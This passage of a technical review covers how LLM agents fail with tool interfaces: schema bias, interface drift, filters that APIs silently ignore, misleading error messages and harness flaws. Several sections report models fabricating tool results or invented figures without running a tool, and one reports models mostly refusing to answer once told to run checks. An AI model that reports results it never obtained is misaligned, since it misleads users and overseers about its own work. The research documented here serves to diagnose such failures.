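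In one application, the model called `functions.click_tool`, which was not in the list of tools. In another, the harness crashed on the coordinates `x=331 y=79` because it required a comma. A third application changed a requested scroll of 200 pixels to 500. A developer who blamed the model for the last two errors would fix the wrong component.

### Names and habits carried over from training

One proposed cause is that models write the calls they learned in training instead of those the schema specifies. To measure how often a planner had chosen the right action but written it in the wrong form, Liu and colleagues scored the runs again with a harness that ran the corresponding original action when a call broke the schema but its meaning was clear.

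With fully merged tools, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success by 69 points, almost exactly as much as merging had lowered it. Qwen3-4B gained 38 points. These models often chose the right action but called the original tool by name, when only the merged tool was available.

A merged schema still lists the original tool names as allowed values of `operation`, so the model can copy `query_orders` from the schema and mistake it for a tool. It may be carrying over the usual pattern of one name per function, which is not quite the same as remembering a specific name from training.

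Coding agents can also call tools they learned in training when those tools aren't available. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with only a command line and none of the usual ready-made tools. Nemotron-3 30B fell back on tool calls from its training, and 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, ended after such calls.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) trained models on a set of tools and then gave some of the tools meaningless names. For a tool that calculates distances, the rate of calls to the old name was 7.9% before training, 22.0% after 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), and 8.4% after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. The two methods are hard to compare because the amounts of training were so different.

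Qi and colleagues found that models have favourite argument names as well as favourite tool names. When given a tool's name without its schema, models tended to write the same argument names repeatedly. When the real schema used different names, Llama-3.1-8B invented an argument name in 8.4% of cases where this habit was weakest and 35.0% where it was strongest. The rate of wrong values rose much less, from 7.8% to 16.2%, so habit seems to explain wrong names better than wrong values.

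If models prefer certain names, a developer could simply use them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, propose a method for this called PA-Tool. It shows the model a tool's description and samples 32 possible names. Each candidate $s_i$ then gets a score for the number of other candidates that closely resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

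Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate. The name with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. PA-Tool renames arguments the same way and does not change the model.

On MetaTool, a test of choosing among 199 tools, the new names raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks that need several tools from 78.7% to 88.3%. Its calls to plausible tools that do not exist fell by 80%. The benefit was smaller on τ-Bench, where an agent serves a customer over a whole conversation. Such errors fell from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models generally gained less.

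These results don't show that familiarity caused the improvement, because many of the new names are also clearer. PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, which turns text into letters made of symbols, to `ascii_converter`. Human reviewers preferred the new name in about half of their comparisons and the old one in about a tenth. Names that two people chose helped Llama-3.1-8B nearly as much. Lee and colleagues found that repeated training on a set of schemas made a model's suggested names more alike, which supports their use of the score as a sign of familiarity but doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of clarity.

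How much tool names matter also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues replaced tool names with strings such as `fn_1748c5` and kept the descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 54% to 27%, but no other model's changed by more than 3 points. In Qi and colleagues' test, renaming more than doubled how often Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool. A likely reason for the difference is that Qi and colleagues scored a single answer, while Liu and colleagues let a planner correct a rejected call, so a mistaken call made out of habit may have led to one extra call rather than a failed task.

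### Interface drift

Tools also change after an agent is in use. The shop's developer might rename `start_date` to `from_date` and forget to update an example in the description. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) uses *interface drift* to mean changes to what the model sees while the tool itself works as before. The paper tests outdated examples in descriptions, renamed or reordered arguments, and extra tools with similar descriptions, but not renamed tools.

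Most of the drop in accuracy came from the extra tools. On 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, a test built from conversations among several people, outdated examples lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by 1.3 points, and changed arguments lowered it by 0.7. One extra tool lowered it by 4.7 points, and all three changes together lowered it by 5.0. The first two drops amount to only about four and two tasks, so they may be noise.

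An outdated example is a mild error, because the schema still shows the current names. A plainly false description can do more harm. In a small test in *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), false descriptions lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by 21.1 points, while adding or removing a tool lowered it by about 5.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' repair procedure, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no training and works in three steps:

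1. A validator checks the call's tool name, required arguments and structure against the current schema. A valid call goes ahead.
2. If the call names no tool, the model sees the available tools again and chooses one.
3. The model receives the task, the current schema, its invalid call and a list of the errors, and writes a corrected call.

The procedure raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with the changed interface from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 BFCL tasks. It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 33 of the 45 BFCL tasks that the model had solved with the original interface but failed with the changed one. It broke no correct calls. Some of the improvement is unrelated to drift, because the procedure also fixed 22 tasks that the model had failed with the original interface.

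A second attempt alone achieved little. In a separate comparison, running the same prompt again gave 72.7% and 61.0%, while telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools gave 75.3% and 62.5%. Most of the improvement from the repair seems to come from the detailed list of errors. The repair ran on 16% of the DICE-BENCH tasks and 32% of the BFCL tasks. Compared with the first attempts alone, it increased token use by about a third on DICE-BENCH and about half on BFCL.

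Among other models on BFCL, the procedure raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama-4-Scout's only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because that model often failed to name a tool even when asked again. Drift lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and the procedure brought it back to 86.0%.

The validator can only catch calls that break the schema. On DICE-BENCH, 22 of the 85 wrong calls under drift passed validation, so they were not repaired. A request for the March 2025 orders would also pass. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also designed the changes themselves, although six of the 11 real changes they checked in the Notion and Stripe developer logs were of the same kinds.

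### What training fixes

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 tasks to test whether training would remove schema bias. They trained some versions on only the original schema and others on a mixture of seven. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points. All four schemas in the table were in the mixture. The "Instruction" column shows the effect of adding to the prompt one sentence that explains how to call the tools, without any training.

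| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Fine-tuning, mixture | Reinforcement learning, original only | Reinforcement learning, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | n/a | -8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

More training on the original schema barely helped with transactions or schema discovery. The mixture recovered much of the lost performance, and reinforcement learning did so without the losses on easier schemas that came with fine-tuning. Adding one sentence of explanation also helped considerably with merged tools and schema discovery, so it is the obvious first thing to try.

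Reinforcement learning worked well only when the harness rejected invalid calls. In one experiment, a model trained only on transactions reached 49% on schema discovery, which it had never seen. When the harness silently translated invalid calls during training instead of rejecting them, the model reached about 9%.

To test how far such gains spread, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on seven changes and tested it on others. Success rose by 14.6 points on the changes it had trained on and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them, such as transactions with reference resolution, but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of change. One of the new kinds, merging related tools into a few groups, was close to a change in the training set, merging all of a domain's tools into one.

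The gains were also much smaller outside the simulated domains. On the rewritten benchmarks, the model trained with reinforcement learning on the mixture improved by an average of 3.0 points on the changes it had seen and 0.3 points on the others.

A developer who introduces a new interface therefore has to test it with the model that will use it, and simple trial calls are poor predictors of performance on real tasks. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure in 97% of isolated trials but succeeded on only 28% of the real tasks, while Qwen2.5-32B almost always failed the isolated trials but succeeded on 77% of the tasks. Ranking the schemas by results on a sample of about 100 real tasks per schema gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from all 2,748 tasks, compared with 0.57 for the isolated trials.

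## Rules that schemas, descriptions and error messages leave out

The `status` argument of `query_orders` lists its three allowed values, so if a planner passes "completed", a validator can reject the call and return that list. Suppose the developer had instead declared `status` as plain text, with the description "Order status, e.g. 'paid'". "Completed" would then be a reasonable guess, and the call would pass every automatic check. The shop's server might still reject the unknown word, but it might also return a result without an error. If it returned an empty list, the accountant would read that the shop earned nothing in March. If it ignored the filter and returned every order, refunded orders would count as revenue.

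Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found both behaviours in a single commercial API (a service that other programs call) for searching people by job and employer. They made four calls that differed only in how they wrote two arguments:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
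| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned the standard success code and no error message. The service uses `vp` for vice president and writes the range of 51 to 200 employees with a comma between the numbers. Its schema declares seniority only as text, so it does not rule out `vice_president`. A planner that wrote the second call would conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

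The third call returned 160,884 people, the same number as the fourth, which had no size filter, so the server had accepted the badly formatted range and then ignored it. This is more dangerous than an empty result, which may look suspicious. The list looks normal, although most of the people on it work at companies of the wrong size.

### Telling an empty answer from a discarded filter

No single result can show which of these things happened, so Li and colleagues compare three calls for each argument they test:

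- $C$, a base call without the argument
- $A$, the base call plus a valid value
- $B$, the base call plus an altered value that a language model might plausibly write

They reduce each result to a signature, $\mathrm{sig}$, made up of the number of matches and a fingerprint of the first five rows. The signatures then determine the verdict on $B$:

| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The service, or a validator in front of it, rejects $B$ | Honest error |
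| $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(A)$ | The server interpreted the altered value correctly |
| $B$ is empty and $A$ is not | Silent empty result |
| $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(C)$ | Silent drop: the server discarded the filter |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the server read the value as something different |

For the company size in the example, $C$ gives 160,884 people, $A$ gives 28,417 and $B$ gives 160,884 again, which is a silent drop.

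Live data complicates the comparison. One query returned 3,216,043 matches and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so Li and colleagues sent every base call twice to measure how much the count changed on its own. They also left out 42 of the 135 arguments they tried because even a valid value made no difference to the result. Some servers may discard those arguments every time, in which case the method misses a real fault. Its rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

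### How often interfaces leave the rule out

Li and colleagues first audited 2,501 public descriptions of web services, without calling the services. They searched the 721,320 parameters in these descriptions for rules that a program could check: a list of allowed values, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any such rule, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared in the prose but not in the schema.

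The 15.2% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because many of the other parameters, such as a search phrase or a customer's name, need no list of allowed values. The fault behind the `vice_president` call, a list of allowed values that appears only in prose, affected 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of those on Monid, a paid service that gives agents access to many vendors' APIs. Li and colleagues suggest that developers often generate public documents from program code, which carries the lists over, while people who write descriptions for agents by hand tend to put the list in a sentence.

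They then made 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, all through Monid. The alterations included synonyms, capital letters, plurals and misspelled argument names. In 47 cases the server interpreted the altered value correctly. The others split sharply:

| Rule for the argument | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by a program | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

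The paper's breakdown by vendor adds up to different totals (0 silent failures in 122 cases and 64 in 82) but shows the same pattern.

Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors in the first row, and those calls never reached the vendor. The result therefore shows that a validator catches violations of the rules it has, not that vendors with better schemas handle bad calls better. An agent that called the same vendors directly might get silent failures in the first row too. All four authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, which sells a validating gateway. They point out that the findings reflect badly on Monid's vendors and that the audit also covers public documents, but the live tests still make a validating gateway look useful.

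Independent evidence confirms that servers discard filters. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them failed silently at least once. Ten ignored a wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count, up to 691 times too large. One such mistake was sending `organism=human` to NCBI, which hosts biomedical databases for the US government and expects `human[orgn]` inside the search term. Three APIs dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs that allowed a test of page size, six returned shorter pages than requested without a notice.

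*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, also traced many failures to APIs that gave only partial data or limited filtering. Agent errors were less common, but the sample was too small and selective to estimate a rate.

### What planners did with misleading results

Li and colleagues tested how planners handle rules missing from the schema by giving twelve models from eight families, including Grok-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, ordinary requests such as "Find engineers at US companies". The tool had three arguments that each accepted only a fixed set of terms, and the schema listed none of those terms. The description listed all the terms for two of the arguments, but for the third, `department`, it gave only one of the eighteen: "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'."

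The models made errors in 9 of 178 attempts with the written-out vocabularies. Asked for people with a "verified" email address, they wrote the service's term, `valid`, in all 23 attempts. Asked for vice presidents, they wrote `executive` in 20 of 22 attempts, which was correct because this service returns nothing for `vp`. With `department`, they failed in all 88 attempts, writing terms such as `human_resources` where the service accepts only `hr`. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted values in the schema as an `enum`, the models failed in none of 89 attempts.

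The 88 failures all come from one argument of one service, which Li and colleagues chose because its accepted values were hidden. When they repeated the experiment with two other vendors, none of the 355 calls returned an empty result without an error. One of those services documented no values for its language argument, but this did no harm because every model already knew to use the standard codes, such as `en` and `fr`.

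The other service's documentation gave the condition of a car as "used or new", although the service also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts and got back plausible listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade*, in which the planner weakens the request to fit the documented values. Their three-call comparison can't detect it, because the call is valid and the filter works. Adding the full list of accepted values to the schema removed this error too.

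The figure of 0 in 89 means only that the planner chose values the service accepts, which may still be the wrong ones. The accepted departments that Li and colleagues recovered include `it`, `product` and `research` but nothing for engineering. A planner asked to count engineers has to pick a related department, so its count will include people who aren't engineers and miss many who are.

In a further experiment, the models could see the result, call again and then answer the user, within four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result:

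- In 12% the model tried a different value, which Li and colleagues count as detecting the failure. None of these runs recovered.
- In 41% the answer told the user that the people did not exist, and in 28% it did so without any hedge.
- In 12% the model gave a figure from nowhere, such as 5 to 7 million engineers.

Most answers included some hedge. The retries failed because the models kept guessing synonyms. When looking for security staff, they tried `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the service lists them under `it`.

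### The interface or the model

Li and colleagues conclude that the interface is at fault, and that the fix is "one line of schema rather than a better model". This is convincing for the call itself, because eleven of the twelve models failed at similar rates across the test tasks, and all of them stopped failing once the schema listed the values. A planner can't work out from general intelligence alone that `vp` works at one service and returns nothing at another.

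The argument is weaker for what planners do after the call. An invented figure is hard to blame on the schema, and a planner that finds no engineers in the whole United States has good reason to doubt the result. Some planners did doubt it. One Claude answer noted that the department value might need to be different, but under Li and colleagues' definition that run did not detect the failure, because the model never tried again. The system prompt also asked for "a short direct answer", which did not encourage further investigation.

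A planner could also test the tool by repeating a query that returned nothing, this time without the filter. Li and colleagues recommend this and say it distinguishes a true absence from a misunderstood value. It does so only partly, because their method needs the valid call $A$ for comparison, and a planner in this position doesn't know a valid value. If the filtered call finds nobody and the unfiltered call finds 42 million people, either the value is wrong or the group is empty. The planner can infer from common sense that 42 million people include some engineers, but it couldn't infer whether a small shop had any refunds in March.

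The unfiltered records might help more if they show which words the service uses. One model dropped the filter, received 42,619,384 people, and then guessed `technology`. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests whether agents can learn to use poorly documented tools by watching how the tools behave.

Dip and colleagues tested whether models act on a doubt. They asked seven open-weight models to count the records in a catalogue that match two or three conditions, and made the server misapply the conditions without returning an error. The models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. The harness then checked whether the counts were consistent. In the shop example, the paid orders and the orders that are not paid must add up to all orders. When the sums didn't match, the harness attached a warning to the result, but the models still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs. Their stated confidence fell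 from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Wrong answers after a warning fell to 18.2% when the prompt included one more sentence allowing the answer "cannot be determined", although rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. General advice to be cautious, without the check's evidence, left wrong answers at 73.3%.

Newer models were also affected. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of the faulty runs, which was worse than the average open model. A warning reduced that to 11.3%, but two smaller GPT-5.6 models stayed above 50%. When Dip and colleagues told all three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on tasks with no fault dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

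The interface causes the bad call, but what the user is told also depends on the model and its instructions. A better model can improve what the user is told, but it can't do much to prevent the bad call, because the interface doesn't give it the information it needs.

### Remedies without a measured gain in finished tasks

The obvious remedy is to move rules from prose into a schema. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of this change. Sigdel and Baral wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated three interfaces from it, so that all three contained the same information. The first described the rules in prose. The second stated them in JSON Schema, the machine-readable format of the shop's schemas above. The third added detailed error messages that named the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose software problems from logs,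 settings and code in at most 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

| Average number of calls | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid but unproductive | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The schema reduced malformed calls by about a third, but valid calls that did not advance the task more than tripled. The detailed error messages brought no further improvement. The agent solved none of the tasks with any of the interfaces.

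The experiment ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on only eight tasks. The model never succeeded, so the results are evidence only about malformed calls, not about whether the interface helps a model succeed.

Better descriptions are another remedy, and most of the research on them concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to any compatible agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with code in 10,831 MCP servers collected in March 2025, using a language model to find the faults. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 in which it didn't describe what the tool returns. A planner that relies on a wrong meaning will write a wrong call, and validators won't reject it if the value has the right type.

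To measure the effect on agents, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and improved the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini then chose that server for 72% of requests, against the 20% expected by chance. The experiment measured only which server the model chose, and because the servers in each group were equivalent, choosing the well-described one doesn't mean finishing more tasks. The result is therefore more useful to developers who want to attract users than to those trying to reduce agents' errors.

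### Remedies that raised task success

Strict schemas did improve final answers in one setting. Dip and colleagues gave their seven open models counting tasks on nine real public APIs, after changing one filter name in the documentation. When nothing checked the models' arguments, they got only 3.5% of the counts right, because the servers ignored the misnamed filter. Requiring tool calls to go through a strict schema raised this to 66.3%. A simpler check, which rejected any argument missing from the API's published list, did slightly better at 70.8%. With correct documentation, the models had scored 92.1%.

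How much a schema check helps depends on where the mistake is. On iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, Dip and colleagues kept the argument's name correct but documented the wrong date format. The name check accepted every call, and all the answers were wrong. A schema also cannot check a filter inside a free-text search string, as at NCBI. Even a strict schema can be awkward to use, since schemas that offer the same actions can have very different success rates.

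Rewriting descriptions has also raised task success. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that finds the year of a scientific publication. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation". Once the description specified a full title, the agent searched for the *Principia* under its full Latin name.

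Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write such descriptions. Early in training it saw records of successful and failed calls along with each tool's original description. Later examples increasingly left the records out, so the model had to produce the same improvements from the schema and the old description alone. It can therefore rewrite a new tool's description before anyone has called the tool. The table shows the share of requests that GPT-4.1 completed with three kinds of description, for tools that were not in the training data:

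| Test | Original | Rewritten by a general model following guidelines | Rewritten by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

The gain is small on single-step tasks, where a general model with a good prompt does just as well. It is larger when a request needs several tools. In tests that gave the planner up to 150 additional tools to choose from, the trained model's descriptions raised success by an average of 61% relative to the originals. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the new descriptions added only 1.4 points for Gemini-3-pro-preview.

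These figures are hard to apply to real plans for two reasons. In the table's experiments, the harness ran the correct call after each step whatever the agent had chosen, so errors never accumulated. A step also counted as successful if the agent picked the right tool and the call ran without failing, so a call might pass even if the server silently ignored its filter.

The rewriting can also introduce errors. For a tool that scores how walkable an address is, the trained model added precise limits on latitude and longitude and specified that one option accepts only `'1'`. It inferred all of this without calling the service. Guo and colleagues consider these inferences correct, but they acknowledge that the model may invent limits that a server doesn't enforce. A planner would follow those limits as if they were real. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the model invents them.

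Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, found a smaller benefit and larger drawbacks. They used a language model to fill in what was missing from real MCP descriptions, such as the purpose, the limits and the meaning of each argument. Task success on a benchmark of MCP tools rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps, and performance got worse in about one in six combinations of model and subject area. Shorter descriptions often worked as well as full ones, and leaving out the examples did no measurable harm. That fits what Li and colleagues saw with "e.g. 'executive'", a lone example that led every model to guess.

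Error messages can have the largest effect, but only for some errors. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included instructions for what to do next, and about half of those instructions depended on something the server cannot detect, such as whether the reader has a command line. For example, a developer can follow the message "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", but an agent that can only call tools has nowhere to run the command.

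Xu and Wu then interrupted tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with a failed call, varied the error message, and let five OpenAI models continue. The table shows how often the models still completed the interrupted part of the task. The messages in the third column contain an instruction that the agent can't carry out with its tools, either a terminal command or, for the rate limit, "Wait before retrying." The messages in the last column name a tool to call.

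| What went wrong | "Operation failed" | Cause only | Cause and a step outside its tools | Cause and a tool to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% | 84% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% |

When the login expired, the models had a login tool that they had already used earlier in the conversation, but the terminal command made many of them give up. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, fell the most, from 75% to 6%, and often asked the user to sign in. GPT-5.5 fell only from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu attribute this difference to newer models following written instructions more literally. That is plausible, but they compared models from only one company on 24 login scenarios.

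The rate-limit result needs some caution because the repeated call always succeeded at once in this test, which rewarded models that ignored the limit. A real server might well reject an immediate second call. If the agent has no way to wait, stopping is a sensible response to a real limit, and the harness would have to do the waiting.

Developers who use other people's servers can't rewrite the error messages, but they can edit them before the model sees them. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence about what to do next. After an expired login, this brought recovery back up from 45% to 82%. When a permission was missing, deleting a correct next step would do harm, because models that saw only the cause never recovered.

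When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the wording of the error message made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the drift experiments of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in which a detailed list of errors helped much more than a bare notice. The results probably differ because the mistakes were of different kinds. A model that wrote "40 gallons" where the tool needs a number can see the problem by rereading its call. Rereading won't reveal a renamed argument or a tool's private vocabulary, so the message has to supply the missing rule. In Li and colleagues' tests, all 113 rejections by Monid's validator named the argument and its legal values. The 14 rejections by the vendors consisted of "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

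Better wording doesn't help if the tool doesn't report the error as an error. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 407 fault reports for MCP servers and found five in which a tool logged an operation as successful although it had not had the intended effect. Such faults are probably more common than that, since somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. For Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, researchers started 1,470 MCP servers and called their tools automatically. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results without an error flag described an error in their text. One tool for searching academic papers returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." A harness that relies on the flag would record all of these calls as successes.

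## Results reported for tools that never ran

A planner can also report a result when no tool has run, as Llama 4 Scout did when it invented the weather in London. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often 13 models do this and traced most cases to a flaw in the harness.

### An answer written before the call runs

Gurram's tasks mostly used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The harness follows the *ReAct* pattern: the model writes a line starting with "Action" to call a tool, and a line starting with "Final Answer" when it has finished. In the shop, a single output could look like this:

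```text
Action: query_orders {"start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2026-03-31", "status": "paid"}
Final Answer: The shop's paid orders in March came to $2,340.
```

The call is correct, but it never runs:

1. The model writes the call. The harness doesn't stop generation there, so the model continues.
2. The model writes an answer with the kind of figure the tool would return.
3. The parser looks for a final answer before it looks for a call. It finds one and ends the run.

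The real total was $2,500, but $2,340 looks just as plausible.

The nine proprietary models finished 469 of their 1,350 runs without executing a tool. In 462 of those runs, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. Even the trace can mislead a developer, because it contains a well-formed call right before the answer and only the missing tool result shows that nothing ran.

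### Model and harness together

The table shows how often each model invented a result. A simple rule flags a run if no tool returned anything and the answer still states a result or claims an action. The last column shows GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of the same runs.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Invented result (rule) | Invented result (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
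| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 88.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
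| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |

The rule's rates are lower bounds. The judge agreed with 96% of the cases the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the cases the judge flagged. Neither column has been checked against human labels yet.

The harness in this experiment also corrupted an argument of the first call. This hardly affects the runs discussed here, because a run without a call has no argument to corrupt. Using a separate check, Gurram found that Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in 51% of runs, whether or not the harness corrupted the argument.

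The call doesn't run because of the harness, but what the answer then contains depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini executed no tool in 120 of its 200 runs, and the judge found an invented result in 29 of them. GPT-4.1-mini executed no tool in 30 runs, but the judge found an invented result in 28 of them. Model size is also a poor guide to whether a model will call a tool. Qwen2.5-7B called one in all but one run, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B often didn't.

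The same model can behave differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B issued calls in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the interface returns a call as a separate object instead of a line of text. It therefore invented a result without making a call in at most 6.5% of runs under native function calling, compared with at least 17% here. This comparison covers only one model.

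Simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the fabrication. In a pilot, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without a successful call on 13.8% of tasks with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Only GPT-4.1's rate differed much, and it was 8.8 points lower with real tools. When a model's two runs differed, the difference usually began before any tool ran, with the model's decision about whether to call one. The pilot's measure is looser than the one in the table, since it seems to count a model as fabricating when it correctly answers a reasoning question without a tool.

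Gurram suggests stopping generation after an action, rejecting a final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run, or switching to native function calling. The first two are small changes to the harness, so a developer who still parses calls out of plain text has little reason not to make them.

### Invented results in newer models

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some later models have invented tool results too. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic asked models to perform tasks such as reading a file or querying a database without giving them the necessary tool. Earlier Claude models frequently wrote a fake call and then a fake result. Mythos Preview tended to say that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

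According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of these prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 on 35.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 26.0%. Anthropic had picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so that model looks worse than it is, and none of the figures measures how often a model avoids hallucinating in ordinary use.

An unofficial page, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), collects bug reports from users of Anthropic's coding agent. In one report, the model invented output after some calls in a parallel batch were cancelled. The reports can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that native function calling doesn't fully prevent invented results, particularly when the harness returns nothing for a call.

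### Guessed values in plans written beforehand

A planner that writes its whole plan before running any of it can't wait for tool results, as Gurram's models could have. It writes the call to `add_numbers` before it has the orders, and the email before it has the total in euros. If the plan format requires a number in those places, the planner has to make one up. The same thing happens if a step-by-step planner issues `add_numbers` and `convert_currency` at the same time, because `convert_currency` needs the result of `add_numbers`.

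The usual solution is a *named placeholder*. The planner gives each step a name and writes that name wherever a later step needs the result:

```json
[{"id": "orders", "name": "query_orders",
  "input": {"start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2026-03-31", "status": "paid"}},
 {"id": "total", "name": "add_numbers",
  "input": {"numbers": "{orders.usd}"}},
 {"id": "euros", "name": "convert_currency",
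  "input": {"amount": "{total}", "to_currency": "EUR"}},
 {"id": "email", "name": "send_email",
  "input": {"recipient": "accountant@example.com",
            "body": "Paid orders in March came to {euros} euros."}}]
```

The harness runs `query_orders` and stores the result under `orders`. Before the next call, it replaces `{orders.usd}` with the list 1200, 800, 500, and so on until the email contains 2,250. The model never writes these figures, so it can't invent or miscopy them. If a step fails, the harness has nothing to fill in and can ask for a new plan.

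A placeholder for the amounts must name the field that holds them, `usd`, and the planner has to guess that name unless the tool declares an output schema. The harness will also fill in an incomplete result, such as the first 100 of 240 orders, without raising an error. And a placeholder can't stand for a judgment, so a planner that writes "Revenue recovered well in March" in the email is still guessing the result.

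Some models write placeholders even when the harness doesn't support them. In Gurram's runs without a tool call, some answers consisted only of placeholders, and Gurram didn't count these as fabrication. These answers give the user no information, but the user can see that something is missing.

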